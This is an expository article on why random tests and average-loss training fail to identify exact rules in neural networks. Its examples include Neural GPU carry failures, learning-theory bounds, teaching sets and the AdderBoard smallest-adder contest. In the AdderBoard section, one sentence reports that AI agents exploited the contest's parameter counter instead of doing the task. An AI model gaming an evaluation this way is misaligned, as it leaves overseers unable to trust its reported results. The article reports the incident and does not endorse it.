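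Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or serious complications. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the general form for classifiers: with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n, or about 4.6/n for 99% confidence.

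Langford also warns against a common way of calculating error bars from the spread of right and wrong answers in the test. When the network makes no errors, there is no spread, so the error bars shrink to zero, as if the test had proved the network perfect.

The rule also applies to classes of inputs. Suppose a network fails on every input in a class, and a random question falls in that class with probability 0.0003. A random test of 10,000 questions will include none from the class about one time in 20. If the probability is 0.0001, the test will miss the class 37% of the time. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives confidence limits on how common a category can be when it never appeared in the sample.

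Random testing is a very inefficient way to establish that a network is exact. Ruling out even a single wrong answer in five-digit addition with 95% confidence would take 3 × 10¹⁰ random questions, three times as many as checking every sum once.

The bound holds only if the questions are independent and the tester chooses the network before seeing how it does on them. If a researcher trains N networks and reports one because it made no errors on the test, the bound rises from ln(1/0.05)/n to ln(N/0.05)/n. For 729 networks this is 9.6/n, about three times as high.

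The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the questions. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 successes in 604 trials of a system that translates plain-language descriptions into a formal engineering language. This gives a success rate of at least 99.51% with 95% confidence, but only for cases drawn from the mixture it tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same distinction for safety tests of AI models. A test needs enough questions, and they must also represent the inputs the model will receive in use. Adding more questions from the same source meets only the first requirement.

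The bound carries over to another distribution in a weakened form. If an application produces no input more than K times as often as the test distribution does, its error rate is at most K times as high. With K = 100, a limit of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3 in 100. If the application produces inputs that the test could never have drawn, no such K exists.

### The Neural GPU

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, which became an early example of this problem. The network writes its whole input into a grid of numbers, then repeatedly updates every cell from its neighbours. It performs one update per input symbol, so it does more work on longer inputs. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits.

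Kaiser and Sutskever counted an answer from the Neural GPU as correct only if every bit was right, and they saw no errors on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. A more conventional recurrent network with attention got 73% of 25-bit additions right and none at 100 bits. For each result, they trained 729 versions of the Neural GPU with different settings, and usually only a few worked at 2,000 bits. They described the multiplication algorithm as generalising perfectly, "at least as far as we were able to test".

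*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) tested trained Neural GPUs on inputs with regular patterns. The networks got more than 99% of long random sums right, but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 bits.

Random sums almost never contain such carries. A column of a binary sum passes on an incoming carry when exactly one of its two bits is 1, which happens half the time. A carry from a given bit therefore passes through k further columns with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for k = 20. Longer numbers have more places for a carry to start, but even among random 2,000-bit sums, only about 1 in 2,100 has a carry that passes through 20 columns, and about 1 in 2.2 million has one that passes through 30. In decimal addition the probability falls to 10⁻ᵏ, and most of the networks became unreliable after about six digits.

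Multiplication had similar gaps. One network made errors on fewer than 1% of random pairs of 100-digit decimal numbers, but failed much more often on very symmetric numbers. Networks that correctly multiplied 2 × 2 could fail on 000…002 × 000…002, where each 2 follows 99 zeros, producing a string of stray digits in the middle of the answer. One network got 38 of the 100 products of single digits wrong when they were written this way. A random string of 100 digits begins with 99 zeros once in 10⁹⁹ draws, so a random test would almost certainly not include these questions.

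Networks trained with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples, failed on different zero-padded products. Price and colleagues suggest that averaging several networks would remove those errors. Averaging would not help with long carries, because all the networks failed on them.

They also added hard examples with long carries to the training data. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than that. After this training, the network could usually handle longer carries than before, up to the training limit of 20, but not carries of length 30.

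Trying many seeds worked better, but few of them produced a network that handled long carries. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder 1,121 times, each with a different seed, and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. For 94% of the networks, that length was 7 to 9 digits. About 5% reached at least 33 digits, 1% reached at least 52, and the best reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts.

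Testing on random sums would be a poor way to identify the best of these networks. Only about one in 2.4 million sums of two random 100-digit numbers has a carry through eight or more columns. All the other sums have only shorter carries, which both a network that fails at eight columns and one that fails at 112 can handle.

### Digits or whole answers

A score also depends on whether the tester grades individual digits or whole answers. Per-digit accuracy is the share of output digits that are correct, while exact-match accuracy is the share of answers with every digit correct. If a network gets each digit right with probability 99.9% and its errors are independent, it gets all 11 digits of an answer right with probability 0.999¹¹, or about 98.9%. This probability falls to 90.5% for 100 digits and 13.5% for 2,000 digits.

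Digit errors in arithmetic are often not independent, because one lost carry can make several digits wrong. If 99.9% of the digits in a set of 11-digit answers are correct, exact-match accuracy can be anywhere from 98.9%, if each wrong answer has one wrong digit, to 99.9%, if every digit of each wrong answer is wrong.

Per-digit scoring also gives partial credit for a failed algorithm. Suppose an adder drops every carry after it has passed through two positions. For 45,678 + 54,322 it outputs 099,000 instead of 100,000, and three of the six digits are still right. The base-24 Collatz network's wrong answers are 9.4 digits long on average, and 4.5 of those digits are correct, so per-digit scoring would roughly halve its apparent error rate. A test that accepted any answer within 1% of the correct value would hide even more, counting 84% of the network's errors as correct.

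Partial credit is useful for diagnosis. Charton and Narayanan examined how close their networks' wrong answers came to the right ones and discovered that the networks were miscounting steps. But only exact-match accuracy measures how often a network produces the correct output.

### When average accuracy is the right measure

Someone who uses a network may reasonably reply that rare failures don't matter much. Price and colleagues grant that low error on a specific distribution is extremely useful in practice, even though they find it unsatisfying for simple algorithms. The reply can be made precise. If an error on class c costs L(c), the expected cost of using the network once is

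Σ_c P(c) (1 − a(c)) L(c)

If every error causes the same loss L, the expected loss is L × (1 − accuracy). A user who knows the distribution should then choose the network with the highest accuracy on it, whether its errors are scattered or all in one class.

Whether the 84.7% accuracy of Charton's base-10 network is adequate depends on the use. It may be enough for simplifying fractions, because the network's wrong answers are nearly always common divisors that are too small. Dividing the top and bottom by one of these preserves the fraction's value, but can leave a fraction like 21/35 that could be simplified further. The errors could be more serious in a program that checks whether two numbers have a common factor greater than 1. The network answers 1 for about 72% of random pairs, and roughly 16% of those pairs do have such a factor.

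The reply also assumes that errors stay separate, but an error can affect later results when a program feeds each answer into the next calculation. A counter that repeatedly adds 1, using the adder that drops a carry after two positions, counts correctly up to 999. The next addition gives 0 instead of 1,000, so the counter repeats the numbers from 0 to 999 forever, even though 99.9% of its additions are correct.

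## Why do random examples fail to identify the exact rule?

Rare inputs can be missing from a training set as easily as from a test set. If an adder's training data contain no long carries, true addition and the short-carry adder's rule fit the data equally well. György and colleagues derive from this observation a lower bound on the number of random examples that any learner needs.

### The lower bound

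Take two candidate rules, h and h′, and let q be the probability that they give different answers on a random input. A learner is any procedure that receives n random inputs with their correct answers and returns a rule. The chance that h and h′ agree on all n inputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. When they do agree, the learner receives the same data whichever of the two is the target function. It can return h or h′ but not both, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. If F(h) is the probability that the learner fails when the target is h, then

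F(h) + F(h′) ≥ (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ 1 − nq

With fewer than 1/(2q) examples, the right-hand side is more than 1/2, so the learner fails on h or h′ with probability at least 1/4. If there are more than two candidates, the pair that disagrees least often gives the strongest bound:

q = inf P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) over all pairs of different candidates

Here X is a random input and inf is the greatest lower bound, which for a finite set of candidates is the smallest value. The proof assumes nothing about the learner, so its result holds for any network size or training method.

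### "Greater than" or "greater than or equal to"?

For the rules a > b and a ≥ b, which disagree only on ties, q is the probability of a tie. With random 20-bit numbers this is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, so a network that learned the wrong rule would score 99.9999%. The bound is 1/(2q) = 2¹⁹, or about 524,000 examples. With that many examples, the chance of seeing no ties is still about 61%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3.1 million examples, and adding one bit to each number doubles both example counts.

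Both rules are simple, and both answer "yes" about half the time. They are linear classifiers, which multiply each input bit by a weight, add a constant and answer "yes" if the total is at least zero. For a ≥ b, the weights are the place values of the bits, with a minus sign for b, and the constant is 0, so the total is a − b. The rule a > b has the same weights and differs only in its constant, which is −1, so the total is a − b − 1.

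The bound becomes far larger if any linear classifier could be the target. For every 20-bit number c, one of these classifiers agrees with a ≥ b on every pair except a = b = c. Its total is a − b + (k − 1)/100, where k is the number of bits in which a differs from c. The last term is too small to matter unless a = b, and it is negative only when a = c. This classifier differs from a ≥ b on one input in 2⁴⁰, so the bound rises to 2³⁹, about 550 billion examples.

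### Why a small average error needs few examples

The standard guarantee in learning theory, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is much easier to meet. It requires the learner to be "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule has an average error of at most ε on the distribution that supplied the examples. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) applies this standard to transformers. If the only candidates are a > b and a ≥ b, a learner that ignores its data and always returns a > b meets the standard for any ε above 2⁻²⁰ on uniformly random pairs.

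A larger set of candidates needs some data, but not much. The earlier bound for a tester who picks one of N networks because it made no errors also covers a learner that picks one of N candidates because it fits all n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's average error is at most ln(N/δ)/n. To bring this down to ε, the number of examples must be

n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

There are fewer than 2¹⁶⁰⁰ linear classifiers on 40 bits, so about 111,000 examples are enough for an average error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the target classifier and input distribution. Inputs too rare to appear in training have little effect on the average error. The formula also gives an upper limit on the number of examples needed for exact learning, because any rule with an average error below q must be the target. György and colleagues note that their lower bound is therefore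 within a factor of about log N of the best possible.

### Learners that treat both rules alike

The lower bound guarantees failure on at least one candidate, which may not be the one anyone cares about. A learner that always returns a ≥ b succeeds whenever that is the target. György and colleagues therefore prove a second bound, which applies to a specific target but only to learners with certain symmetries. A learner is symmetric under a transformation g if transforming the training data D transforms the learned rule in the same way:

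A(gD) = gA(D)

where A(D) is the rule that the learner returns. For a learner with random starting weights, the two sides need only have the same probabilities.

A multilayer perceptron is a network of fully connected layers. Before training, it has no information about the order of its input bits, so rearranging the bits in the same way in every example makes it learn the same rule with its bits rearranged. If the starting weights of its last layer come from a distribution symmetric around zero, swapping "yes" and "no" in the data makes it learn the opposite rule.

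Both changes together turn a ≥ b into a > b. Exchanging the two numbers gives b ≥ a, and exchanging the answers then gives "not b ≥ a", which is a > b. Exchanging the numbers does not change the distribution of uniformly random inputs, so the network must fail equally often on the two rules. With fewer than 524,000 examples, the two failure probabilities add up to more than 1/2, so the network fails with probability at least 1/4 on each rule.

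Transformers encode the position of each token, so they lack the first symmetry, but an untrained transformer treats all tokens alike. Swapping every 0 and 1 reverses the order of a and b, and swapping the two answers as well again turns a ≥ b into a > b. This argument applies to networks that start from random weights, but not to pretrained language models, which no longer treat 0 and 1 alike, or "yes" and "no".

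### Asking questions instead of sampling

The bounds depend on random examples. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studied learners that ask questions. It counted learning as exact only if the learner stops and gives a single, perfectly correct rule. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and asks for the correct answer. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule, and a teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample.

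Angluin gives the example of a learner trying to work out when one poker hand beats another. In a membership query, the learner names two hands and asks whether the first wins. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose the rule that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value, and the teacher would reply with a pair of hands that refutes the rule.

One membership query about any tie is enough to decide between a > b and a ≥ b. When there are many candidates, the learner can use equivalence queries. It keeps a list of the candidates that fit every example so far and proposes the rule that follows their majority vote on each input. Any counterexample eliminates at least half of the list, so N candidates need at most about log₂ N queries. For the linear classifiers on 40 bits, that is at most 1,600 queries instead of 550 billion random examples.

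No computer could store that list of candidates, but some kinds of rule can be learned without it. Suppose the target is a set of conditions that must all hold, each involving at most two of 40 yes-or-no variables. Angluin's learner starts with every possible condition and deletes those that a counterexample violates. It finds the exact rule within 81² = 6,561 queries.

In other cases, queries help very little. Suppose the target accepts only one unknown 40-bit string, and the learner may propose only rules of this kind. Each wrong guess may eliminate only one string, so the learner may need 2⁴⁰ − 1 queries. By contrast, about 6,100 random examples are enough for an average error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) also proved that equivalence queries alone cannot identify finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states)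 in a reasonable time. Adding membership queries makes this possible, and researchers use the combination to extract automata from trained networks.

Equivalence queries also require a teacher who can find a counterexample whenever one exists. Angluin suggests random testing as a practical substitute. If enough random inputs reveal no error, the learner proceeds as if the teacher had said "yes". The guarantee then depends on ε and δ again, so the result is only probably approximately correct.

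### When the learner sees every input

E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem concerns a learner that receives every value of a function f in order: f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. After each value, the learner guesses a program that computes f. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on one correct program, even if it never detects that they have settled. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys four decades of research on this model.

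If a program can list all the candidate functions, the learner can always guess the first one on the list that fits the data, and it will eventually settle on a correct one. But Gold's result implies that no learning program can do this for every computable function. The proof builds a function that defeats a given learner:

1. After any finite list of values, the learner has some current guess. The list could continue with 0s forever or with 1s forever, and the guess is wrong for at least one of these.
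2. A successful learner must therefore change its guess at some point along one of the two continuations. An adversary tries longer and longer stretches of each until it finds a change.
3. The adversary keeps those values and repeats the process.

The resulting function is computable, because a program can simulate both the adversary and the learner. Yet the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

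This proof depends on the size of the set of candidate rules, not on the rarity of any input. The theorem therefore does not apply to 40-bit comparisons, which have a finite number of possible inputs. It does matter for rules that cover inputs of every length, such as addition. A learner can identify such a rule from a finite set of examples only if something restricts the candidates.

Some restrictions on the network make it possible to identify the exact rule from a finite set of examples. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they agree on all longer inputs. However, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no algorithm can learn transformers in general with a guarantee that they work at all lengths. Even for one restricted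 kind of transformer, the training inputs must be exponentially long.

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) traces the difference to quantities that keep taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a position or a count. If a learner's answers can depend on such a quantity, then for any training length it has a "twin" that behaves identically on all the training inputs but differently on some longer one. The paper compares this to Saul Kripke's "quus", an invented operation that matches addition on small numbers but not on large ones. A learner limited to the current symbol, a finite set of internal states and a finite set of records has no such twin once the training inputs are long enough. For binary addition, the paper gives a sufficient size of 9, provided the learner matches every step of the procedure and not just the final answer.

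### Choosing the examples

In an algorithmic task, the trainer knows the target function and can choose informative examples instead of relying on random sampling to produce them. A teaching set is a set of examples from which a particular learner recovers a particular rule exactly. A maximum-margin linear classifier places its dividing plane as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. György and colleagues prove that, for any linear rule on a finite domain with d inputs, this classifier has a teaching set of at most 2d + 2 examples. Two 20-bit numbers have 40 input bits in total, so at most 82 examples are needed.

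For a ≥ b, 41 well-chosen examples are enough:

| a | b | Answer | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 2ⁱ | 2ⁱ | Yes | 20, for i from 0 to 19 |
| 2ⁱ − 1 | 2ⁱ | No | 20, for i from 0 to 19 |

The maximum-margin classifier chooses the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every "yes" example a total of at least 1 and every "no" example a total of at most −1. The examples then determine the weights one at a time:

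1. With inputs 0 and 0, every bit is zero, so the constant must be at least 1. A larger constant would only force larger weights, so the classifier uses 1.
2. The answer for 0 and 1 is "no", so the weight on the last bit of b must be −2 or lower.
3. The answer for 1 and 1 is "yes", so the weight on the last bit of a must be at least 2.
4. The answers for 1 and 2 and for 2 and 2 set the next weights to −4 and 4, and each later pair of examples doubles them again.

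The total is therefore 2(a − b) + 1. For whole numbers, this is positive exactly when a ≥ b, so the classifier is right on all 1.1 trillion pairs.

Other linear rules also fit these 41 examples. For instance, the examples do not include the tie between 3 and 3, so the rule that differs from a ≥ b only on that tie fits them all. Ruling out every rule that differs on a single tie would take all 1,048,576 ties. The teaching set works because the maximum-margin classifier selects a ≥ b from the linear rules that fit the examples.

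The same examples may not work for another learner. György and colleagues expect a multilayer perceptron to do very poorly on such a small set because its symmetries allow too many alternatives. They also say that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to compute. The trainer of a language model can control only part of the data, because the model must also learn language.

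A learner that makes logical mistakes can fail even with a good teaching set. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) considers learners that discard every rule that conflicts with an example. If such a learner wrongly concludes that an example conflicts with the correct rule, it discards that rule permanently.

### Is exact learning essential for general intelligence?

György and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that every step of a deduction has to be correct, and that training for average performance does not ensure this. They point out that developers repeatedly find a benchmark on which a model does badly, add data and retrain. In their view, this cycle suggests that developers already want models that are correct on every distribution, even though they train for something weaker.

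One objection is that the current approach is working. György and colleagues accept that repeated patching might eventually produce a teaching set, or remove nearly all the mistakes that matter in practice. They reply that as societies give AI systems more freedom to act, even an unlikely mistake becomes unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. But this is an argument about safety, and it would apply equally to a system nobody considered generally intelligent.

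A preference for simple rules can help learners fill some gaps in the data, but not all. It would lead them to choose a ≥ b over a ≥ b with an exception when both numbers are 3. It can't help them choose between a ≥ b and a > b, which are equally simple because swapping a and b and reversing every answer turns one rule into the other.

Some evidence suggests that AI models have such a preference. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) discusses a conjecture that transformers extend a rule to longer inputs when the rule can be written as a short program in RASP-L, a programming language that mimics transformer operations. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared two language models with people on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. On 56 puzzles that both people and models sometimes got wrong, the models showed a bias towards simplicity similar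 to people's, though its strength varied.

Whether the preference leads to the right rule depends on the task. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) examines whether the preference can be justified without assuming that the world is simple. That assumption is reasonable for addition. It is much less reasonable for tax laws and insurance payouts, which György and colleagues give as uses for deduction, because both contain many deliberate exceptions.

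A model could also leave the exact work to a tool. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, describe current AI for proofs and programming as a statistical part that proposes answers and a deductive part that checks them. György and colleagues agree that this design guarantees correct results when the input is already in symbols, as in chess or formal mathematics. Mistakes by the statistical part then slow the search but don't make the final answer wrong.

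They reply that most problems arrive in ordinary language, so a learned part must first translate them without error. They cite a theorem prover from early 2025 that correctly translated 76% of problems that resembled its training data and 46% of those that did not. Newer systems may do far better, but a rare mistranslation would still matter. If a model turns "at least 65" into "> 65", the resulting program will follow the wrong rule exactly and fail only at age 65, which a random test could easily miss.

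György and colleagues do not discuss a harder objection, which is that people reason badly in systematic ways and still count as generally intelligent. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models made similar mistakes when single words were changed in problems about cause and effect. Inattention does not fully explain the human errors, because people's accuracy was fairly consistent when they saw the problems again (a correlation of 0.60). *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that in more capable models, a larger share of the errors matched fallacies predicted by a theory of human reasoning.

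If general intelligence means what people have, exact deduction cannot be essential to it. György and colleagues have a more demanding goal, a general intelligence "capable of sound deductive reasoning", which requires exactness almost by definition.

The wider debate in 2026 also depended on what "general intelligence" means. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered the title question with "The evidence is clear". Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus disagreed in *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. Marcus argues at greater length in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Flexibility is a different requirement from exactness, since a pocket calculator is exact within its range but not at all flexible.

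Other researchers have adopted exactness as a standard without settling what intelligence requires. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) cites György and colleagues' argument and proves that very wide networks can learn certain graph algorithms exactly from chosen instructions. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) similarly requires a system to recognise every valid syllogism (an argument with two premises and a conclusion) and construct a counterexample to every invalid one.

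A tester can check all 256 classic syllogisms, but not every way of wording them. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested GPT-5 (2025) on all 256 with four kinds of terms. GPT-5 judged every syllogism correctly when the terms were long random strings, but made mistakes when they were ordinary words, invented compounds or single letters.

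## Why does training miss exact solutions the network can represent?

An architecture can represent a rule if some setting of its weights computes the rule exactly, but gradient descent from a random start may never reach that setting, even with a good set of examples. Proofs show that transformers can in principle run any program, but, as *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out, they leave open which programs transformers can learn.

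Van den Broeck (2023), in *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, describes how his group trained BERT, an early transformer, on logic puzzles that list some facts and if-then rules and ask whether a statement follows. They proved that there are weights with which an n-layer BERT solves every such puzzle needing at most n − 2 steps of reasoning. After training, BERT got almost 100% of new puzzles right when they came from the same random generator as the training puzzles. It failed on puzzles from a second generator, which covers the same set of possible puzzles with different probabilities.

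Training missed the exact solution partly because BERT learned to use the number of rules in a puzzle as a clue to whether a statement follows from them. Adding a rule can never undo a proof, so statements follow more often in puzzles with many rules. BERT's accuracy fell on puzzles rebalanced so that the number of rules no longer helped predict the answer.

### The smallest transformer that can add

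AdderBoard, a contest run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, directly compares what a transformer can represent with what training can find. Entrants try to build the transformer with the fewest parameters that can add two numbers of up to ten digits. They may set the weights by hand or train them with any general-purpose algorithm. The network must use attention and write its answer one digit at a time, and the code that runs it must contain nothing specific to addition. A parameter used in several places counts once, and fixed sinusoidal position encodings don't count.

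The contest grew out of a test in which two AI coding agents each trained an adder, one with 6,080 parameters and the other with 1,644. By April 2026, the leaderboard's smallest trained network had 62 parameters and its smallest hand-set one had 10. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had already reported a trained network with 57. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) listed the hand-set record as 10 under a strict reading of the rules, with a disputed entry at 6, and presented a new design with 5. An AI agent produced that design in one eight-minute run, but in the next session the agents exploited the parameter counter instead.

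So few parameters are enough because a network can use its own output to compute each carry. Suppose it writes the sum starting from the units digit. Let x and y be the input digits in the column it has just finished, and z the digit it wrote there. Then x + y − z is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it did not. The network needs only this number and the next two input digits to write the next digit, however far the carry has travelled. Because 0 and 9 are far apart, the network can distinguish the two cases even if its arithmetic is imprecise. Ganesan's five-parameter network uses this kind of feedback to compute its carries.

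Some other designs need more precision. A 36-parameter entry uses attention whose shares fall by a factor of ten from one position to the next, so the weighted average works like a decimal number. It runs in 64-bit arithmetic because the more common 32-bit format keeps only about seven significant digits, too few for a ten-digit number.

Zarechnev called the difference between hand-set and trained sizes the "discoverability gap". In March 2026, the smallest hand-set networks he knew of had 36 to 40 parameters, so his 57-parameter trained network was about 1.4 times as large. It is 11 times as large as Ganesan's design. These ratios are only a rough measure of what training misses, because no one has shown that training cannot work with fewer than 57 parameters, and people contributed a lot to the trained record too. Zarechnev went from 242 parameters to 57 in twelve steps, often by inspecting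 the trained weights, noticing a regularity and building it into the next architecture.

### What the contest's test can detect

An entry qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. On the April leaderboard, all 21 hand-set networks scored 100%, although one had not yet been run on the official test. Only 8 of the 19 trained networks scored 100%, and the rest scored between 99.03% and 99.999%.

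A network can easily meet the pass mark without adding correctly. The short-carry adder, which fails when a carry passes through three or more columns, would get about 99.7% of random ten-digit sums right and pass. If it also failed when a carry passed through two columns, it would get about 96.4% right and miss the mark.

The contest's checking program adds ten fixed questions to the 10,000 random ones, for a total of 10,010. The fixed questions include sums with the longest possible carries, which random questions rarely test. A carry passes through six or more columns in only about 1.8 of every million random ten-digit sums, so a network that failed on all such sums would still have a 98% chance of getting every random question right. The fixed questions would reveal the failure, but a network that got all ten wrong could still score 99.9%.

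A perfect score on the 10,010 test questions is therefore much stronger evidence than a passing score, but the test covers only a tiny part of the 10²⁰ possible questions. The same limit applies to a network with hand-set weights, unless its designer also shows that the calculation works for every combination of digits and incoming carry.

### How little a rare input contributes

Suppose a network gets every input in some class wrong, and one input in a million belongs to that class. Training usually processes examples in batches and changes the weights once per batch. With batches of 64, such an input appears about once every 15,600 batches. A training run of 60,000 batches, the same number of steps as Zarechnev's, would include about four of them.

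The class also has almost no effect on the average loss. Even if the network gives the correct answers a probability of only 1 in 22,000, the loss on each of these inputs is 10, and the class adds 10 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.00001 to the average. If the average loss on everything else is 0.01, fixing the whole class would lower the total by 0.1%, which is less than a slightly better fit to the common inputs would.

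The gradient gives a more exact comparison. When there are two candidate answers, raising the margin m slightly reduces the loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), at a rate of

1 / (1 + eᵐ)

This rate is close to 1 for a badly wrong answer and never exceeds 1, so the rare class contributes at most 10⁻⁶ to the average over all inputs. A correct answer with a margin of 5 still has a rate of 0.0067. If all the common inputs have that margin, their total contribution is about 6,700 times that of the rare class. When the two push a weight in opposite directions, the weight therefore moves in the direction that fits the common inputs.

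The common inputs' contribution falls to 10⁻⁶ only when their margins reach about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. The rare class does eventually influence training under cross-entropy, but the network may have to become extremely confident about the common inputs first.

Some classes are far rarer. In ten-digit addition, a carry from the units column passes through all nine remaining columns with probability 0.45 × 10⁻⁹. Such a sum would appear in about one of every 35 million random batches of 64.

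### Why the last errors take so long

Training also slows down as the answers improve. If gradient descent acts directly on a single margin, the margin grows at a rate of about e⁻ᵐ once it is well above zero. Solving this equation gives

m ≈ log t

where t is the training time. Each further increase of 1 in the margin takes e ≈ 2.7 times as long as the one before. Under this approximation, getting from 0 to 5 takes 147 units of time, and getting from 5 to 10 takes about 21,900.

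To test how much this matters when the data are ideal, György and colleagues trained a linear classifier to decide whether a ≥ b, using a small teaching set whose maximum-margin classifier is exact. Gradient descent reached the exact solution, but so slowly that they plotted training time on an exponential scale. Larger steps may help with linear classifiers, but György and colleagues leave open whether they would also help with language models.

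The experiment relies on a 2018 proof by Daniel Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the maximum-margin classifier if some linear rule fits all the training data. Once every answer is right, multiplying all the weights by a number above 1 lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing. Suppose two correct examples have totals of 1 and 1.5. After the weights grow twentyfold, the totals are 20 and 30, and the first example's loss is about 22,000 times the second's. Only the examples nearest the dividing plane then affect its position, and the plane moves as far from them as it can.

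### A maximum-margin rule that is wrong

The maximum-margin classifier need not be the exact rule. Suppose a trainer takes the 41-example teaching set for 20-bit numbers and replaces each comparison of 2ⁱ − 1 and 2ⁱ with one of 0 and 2ⁱ. The answers are still "no", and a ≥ b still fits all 41 examples, but the classifier now learns something else:

1. The example with two zeros sets the constant to 1, as before.
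2. The answer for 0 and 2ⁱ is "no", so the weight on that bit of b must be −2.
3. The answer for 2ⁱ and 2ⁱ is "yes", so the weight on that bit of a must be 2.

Every bit now has a weight of the same size, and the total is

2 × (number of 1s in a − number of 1s in b) + 1

The classifier checks whether a has at least as many 1s in binary as b. It accepts 1 ≥ 2, because each number has a single 1, and rejects 4 ≥ 3. On random pairs of 20-bit numbers, it is right about 63% of the time. The exact rule needs weights as large as 2²⁰, about a million, to keep its output at least 1 away from zero on these examples, as the classifier does. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that keep this distance, so training moves away from the exact rule even though that rule makes no mistakes.

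Random examples usually lead to less drastic errors, but they don't remove the problem. When György and colleagues drew examples evenly from the pairs closest to the correct dividing plane, the number of examples the maximum-margin classifier needed to become exact still grew exponentially with the number of bits.

### Training that destroys an exact solution

The same reasoning applies to a network that starts out exact. Cross-entropy is never zero, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights even once the network gets every training example right. In the example above, a classifier that starts with the exact weights for a ≥ b will eventually turn into the one that counts 1s.

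*Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2024) reports this kind of failure in a transformer. Van den Broeck's group set the weights so that the network simulated the correct reasoning algorithm for the logic puzzles, then trained it further on examples, which made it "un-learn" the algorithm. The result appears on a lecture slide marked as a preview, with no data and the comment "we don't understand what is going on".

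György and colleagues suggest, by analogy with linear classifiers, that cross-entropy is the cause. They argue that the network would have stayed exact if training had minimised the number of wrong answers instead, and possibly if it had used the hinge loss. The hinge loss is 1 − m when the margin m is below 1 and zero otherwise, so an exact network whose margins are all at least 1 already minimises it. But gradient descent can't use a count of wrong answers, and György and colleagues consider the hinge loss a poor fit for language models, which choose among many tokens. Their explanation is plausible, but no one has shown that it accounts for the transformer's behaviour.

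### Large weights and leaking memory

People who train networks often add a penalty for large weights to the loss, hoping to get a simpler rule. An L1 penalty adds up the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) show in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* that such penalties can make an exact solution score worse than an approximate one.

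Their task uses strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb. The network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next. It can't predict when the first b will come, but from then on every symbol is fixed, and the string must end after the nth b.

Lan and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network whose memory c changes by the rule

new c = f c + i g

The gate f controls how much old memory the network keeps, and the gate i controls how much new information it adds. Both lie between 0 and 1. In the hand-built version, both gates equal 1, and g is 1 for each a and −1 for each b. The memory therefore always holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, which for every n reaches zero exactly when the string should end.

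A gate computes 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) from its input z, so it gets close to 1 only when z is large. The hand-built network uses an input of 127, which puts the gate within about 10⁻⁵⁵ of 1, and rounding removes the difference. With an input of 5, the gate would be 0.993, and after 72 steps the memory would have lost 38% of what it stored for the first a. An L2 penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, which is 16,129 for a weight of 127 and 25 for a weight of 5, so it favours the version that loses stored information.

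Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and random seeds. The best one was trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73, its count had leaked so much that it predicted the end of the string one b too early. In the distribution the training strings were drawn from, n is 73 or more about 5 times in a trillion, so this error had practically no effect on the training loss.

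They then compared several objectives around each network by moving its weights in two random directions. The lowest values they found were:

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
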